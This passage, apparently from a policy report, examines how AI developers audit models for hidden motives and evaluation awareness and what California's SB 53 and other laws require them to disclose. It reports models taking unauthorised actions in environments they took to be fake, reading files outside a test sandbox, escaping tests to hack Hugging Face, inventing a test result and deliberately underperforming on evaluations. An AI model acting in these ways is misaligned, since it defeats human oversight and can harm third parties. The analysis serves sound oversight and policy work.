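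The warning did not lead to a higher risk rating for the next models. In June, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to Claude Opus 4.8. The summary of the model's system card first rated its alignment risk "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 was dated 24 July, six days before the first disclosure. It repeated the "very low" rating for Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, and found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

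In the September card for version 5.1, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" and gave the incidents as the reason. The audits had already identified the tendency, but Anthropic raised the rating only after models had acted on it in real systems, not in response to any finding from inside the models.

Researchers concerned about evaluation awareness had mostly feared that a model would behave well because it recognised a test. In these incidents, the models instead behaved badly in what they wrongly treated as a simulation. A model that breaks a rule in an environment it takes to be fake may expect to harm nobody, but that could excuse it only if it can always tell a simulation from reality.

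The September card covers this danger. The audit for version 5.1 includes a measure of harmful actions that a model takes after concluding that its situation is not real. The NLA investigator also found transcripts in which the model seemed to think its environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway.

### What an overseer can conclude

Like SAE features, an NLA's descriptions are most useful to an overseer as leads to check. The Russian replies led researchers to faulty training data, and anyone with access to that data could confirm the fault without trusting the NLA. The claim that a model privately suspects it is being tested has no such independent confirmation, but an overseer can still use it to compare models or tests as long as the method stays the same.

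An overseer learns much less from a clean result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden motive and that an audit finds such motives 15% of the time, with no false alarms. It catches 15 models and clears 985, of which 85 still have a hidden motive, so the chance that a cleared model has one is 8.6%, down only slightly from 10%. If the audit found 75% of the motives, that chance would be 25 in 925, or 2.7%. Repeating the weaker audit ten times would find about 80% of the motives if the attempts were independent. They may not be, because an auditor who reads the wrong layer could fail every time for the same reason.

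The 15% comes from one small model with one artificial motive, so the true rate for a model such as Mythos 5.2 could be much higher or lower. Without a known detection rate, overseers cannot work out how reassuring a clean audit should be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Anthropic also conducts most of these audits itself, including the majority of the version 5.1 evaluations. Claude models took part in almost every stage of those evaluations. One Claude model was the subject, modified copies of Claude turned the subject's activations into text, and another Claude model investigated the text and sorted the findings. If these models all miss the same kind of problem, the human reviewers at the end may never see it.

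Anthropic has published embarrassing findings, including the invented test result, which is some evidence of good faith, but readers can't know what it left out. Outside testers sometimes find problems too. During tests of Mythos 5.1, a partner organisation saw the model reading files outside its test environment. Anthropic reported this and rated it a low-severity incident.

Researchers elsewhere can examine the method, though not the results for Claude. Anthropic has released the method's training code and NLAs for several models with public weights. It has also published a copy of the model with the planted motive, based on Meta's Llama 3.3, and the copy's training data. Anyone with enough computing power can use these to measure how often an NLA invents things or finds the motive. They would need Mythos 5.2's activations to check whether it represented a situation as a test.

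Without that access, outsiders mostly have to study the documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, not the models themselves. Such a comparison can show that one developer reports less than another, but not whether any of them has interpreted its own model correctly.

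An overseer could test the auditors without reading any activations. In 2025, one group at Anthropic planted the motive and kept it secret from the groups that searched for it. A regulator could similarly have independent researchers plant several different faults in copies of a new model, then count how many the developer's auditors find without help. This would give the detection rate missing from the calculation above, for that audit on that model. The rate might be too high, since planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise unnoticed in training.

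## What California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes developers disclose

Large AI developers such as Anthropic published safety policies and system cards before any law required them to. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, made much of this compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests of some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 doesn't prescribe tests, but it requires the largest developers to publish how they deal with the risk of catastrophe and to follow what they publish.

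### Who must disclose what

The act applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Later training of the model counts towards the total. For example, if a company used 8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the act would apply. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

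The act, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The act therefore doesn't cover a biased loan model or a wrong diagnosis.

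| What the developer provides | Who must provide it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and languages | All frontier developers | The public |
| A framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk | Large developers | The public |
| Summaries of each new model's risk assessments and their results | Large developers | The public |
| Summaries of risks from the developer's own internal use of its models | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
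| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services |

All five duties concern the developer's conduct, basic facts about a model or the results of tests. None requires the developer to explain why a model produced a particular output, or to examine or understand the computation inside it. The act mentions a model's weights only to define them and to protect them from theft and tampering.

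The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators and the protection of weights. The developer chooses the thresholds. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, but the act does not specify who may ask to see it. By contrast, if Dun & Bradstreet wants to withhold secret information from CK, it has to show that information to an authority or a court.

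### Which incidents count

Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The act recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and people die or are injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and people die or are injured as a result.
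- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

In the report, the developer must give the date of the incident, describe it briefly, explain why it qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain why the model behaved as it did.

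In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, although The Next Web reported that it fell outside California's disclosure rules. The main reason was probably the act's requirement of harm, since its definitions do not exclude unreleased models. Changes made before the bill passed narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

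In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the act to serious incidents during training and testing, including those in which a model could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Even if they would, the act still has a gap in its coverage of these incidents. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the hack, according to Mission Local.

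The fourth kind of incident comes closest to requiring knowledge of a model's internals, because a developer may need to look inside a model to recognise skilful deception. But the 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident, and the act doesn't require developers to look for deception. A developer that looks carefully may therefore have to report a great deal more than one whose methods cannot detect deception, which has nothing to report.

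The public will learn little about individual incidents, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in January 2027.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees can reveal what a developer leaves out of its documents. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the employee every month on their response.

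If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection is strong but covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility, and according to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators removed contractors. Other employees can rely only on California's general whistleblower law. The Act would probably cover an interpretability researcher who found signs of deception in a model's activations, but it might not cover an engineer who overheard the finding.

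Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only against a large developer. The maximum is $1 million per violation, reduced from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and most of the companies concerned earn far more. Penalties apply to missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and failure to follow the company's own framework. A false statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

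### What OpenAI's framework tells a reader

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's compliance document for SB 53. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people and loss of control over a model. It defines three tiers of increasing ability for each risk except manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory.

The tiers are fairly concrete. A model reaches the second tier for weapons if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the third tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A reader also learns who may propose changes to the framework and which board committee oversees important changes.

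But the framework doesn't show which tier any OpenAI model has reached, since test results go into separate reports and system cards. It also doesn't give the test scores that would suggest a model has reached a new tier. OpenAI says it sets these threshold scores in advance, but the final decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An outsider would find it hard to prove that such a judgment broke the framework. The commitment to outside review is also weak, because OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from external experts.

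The framework's tiers for loss of control are where a reader would most want to know about a model's internals. A second-tier model can reliably evade many kinds of tests, including monitoring of its chain of thought. At the third tier, monitoring the model and its chain of thought can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. Overseers would then need other evidence. Activations are an obvious candidate, but the framework does not mention interpretability.

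Anthropic also wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53. It covers similar risks and adds sabotage by AI. Both companies have kept their older safety policies, which they say may go beyond what the law requires. Keeping the documents separate probably makes any stricter promises in the older policies harder to enforce, because SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and each company has told the state that the new document is its framework. A court could still decide that the older policies count too.

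In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The institute judged that the frameworks still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

### An accusation based on published documents

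Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's own safety framework at the time required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The model had reached that level, but the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place.

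OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had released with the model.

The group didn't need access to the model to make its accusation. It compared what OpenAI had promised with what OpenAI reported, which is how supporters of disclosure hope the law will work. But OpenAI had written the promise and also chose the interpretation by which it claimed to have kept it. A promise of extra safeguards above a stated test score would have left much less room for argument, but SB 53 gives developers little reason to be so precise, because breaking an exact promise is easier to prove.

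### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version, signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law than the original bill was, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make further rules. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill would have let the attorney general read developers' safety plans without redactions. The final version drops this and has the new office oversee the law and receive the reports.

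The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Latham & Watkins. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

An audit makes it harder for a developer to publish a good framework and ignore it, but what it reveals about a model depends on what the auditor examines. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the law. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without checking whether those tests could detect a hidden motive in the model. Lawyers' summaries of the New York and Illinois laws list frameworks, reports and incident notices much like California's, but no duty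 to study a model's internals.

California added an auditing law, SB 813, in September 2026. It creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it the first in the nation, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

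The EU AI Act covers many more kinds of AI, so its duties vary more. The simplest, in Article 50(2), requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to label the output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. The label doesn't have to explain how the system produced the output. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

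The EU gives developers of powerful general-purpose models duties closer to California's. OpenAI's framework also serves as the public summary of a document the company maintains under the EU's code of practice for such models. According to CIO Dive, the code requires technical documentation for EU officials to review. Officials may therefore learn more than the public, though they still depend on the developer's account. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments that took effect in July 2026 also expanded the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office.

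The same amendments postponed the rules for credit scoring and similar uses to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Of the EU provisions described here, only Article 86, on individual decisions, requires an explanation of what a system contributed to a result.

### Whether disclosure is enough

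Supporters of these laws argue that legislators cannot write good technical rules for AI because it changes so quickly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three state laws by the think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for this reason. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better laws later. Companies design and disclose their own safeguards, and public bodies check their claims.

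A law that required much more also might not have passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed and that those close to existing industry practice became law.

For the same reason, SB 53 may have changed little. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quotes a Georgetown University analyst as saying that the companies concerned were "basically already doing these things". Anthropic argues, however, that a law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition intensifies. This benefit is real but limited, because a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification.

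Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent", when catastrophic risks call for proven abilities and verified compliance. This is slightly unfair, since large developers must also publish summaries of their test results and can pay a penalty for breaking their promises. The criticism about verification is stronger, because *Trust but Verify* itself concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Independent experts may also be hard to keep. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

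A model can be dangerous even if its developer publishes honest documents and passes a thorough compliance audit. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 70% on a hacking test. Its new model scores 62%, and the system card reports this correctly. An outsider can confirm that the company kept its promise. But if the model recognised the test and deliberately scored low when it could have scored 80%, it lacks the safeguards it should have. An independent tester might get 62% too, since Taylor and colleagues found that deliberate underperformance is hard to detect.

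To catch this, somebody has to find out why the model scored 62%. Better tests or evidence from the model's activations might show the reason. Disclosure is enough when the danger is that a company will break its commitments or hide what it knows, but not when the company itself does not know.

### Why the law leaves out a model's internals

Legislators have good reason not to require a particular interpretability method. When Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law in 2025, it wanted to avoid writing technical approaches into law that might soon stop making sense. If California had required sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024, developers would now have to use a method that Google DeepMind largely set aside in 2025. A requirement to "understand" a model would be too vague to enforce, because nobody can yet define when a large model is understood.

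Under SB 53, a company that writes in its framework that it will examine every new model's activations for signs of deception must do so or risk a state penalty. It avoids that risk if it does the same work voluntarily without mentioning it there. The law therefore gives companies a reason to leave their most experimental safety work out of their frameworks.

A legislature could ask developers for a result, such as the share of planted faults that their auditors find in copies of each new model, without choosing a method. But SB 53's yearly review is unlikely to lead to such a change. Although the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) described the review as a way to recommend updates to the law, under the law's text the Department of Technology considers only whether to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

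Anthropic has since asked for more than disclosure. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in 2026, proposes that governments should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. An official with that authority would have to judge whether a model was dangerous, as well as whether its developer had followed its own framework, and defend the decision against a company that knows the model far better.
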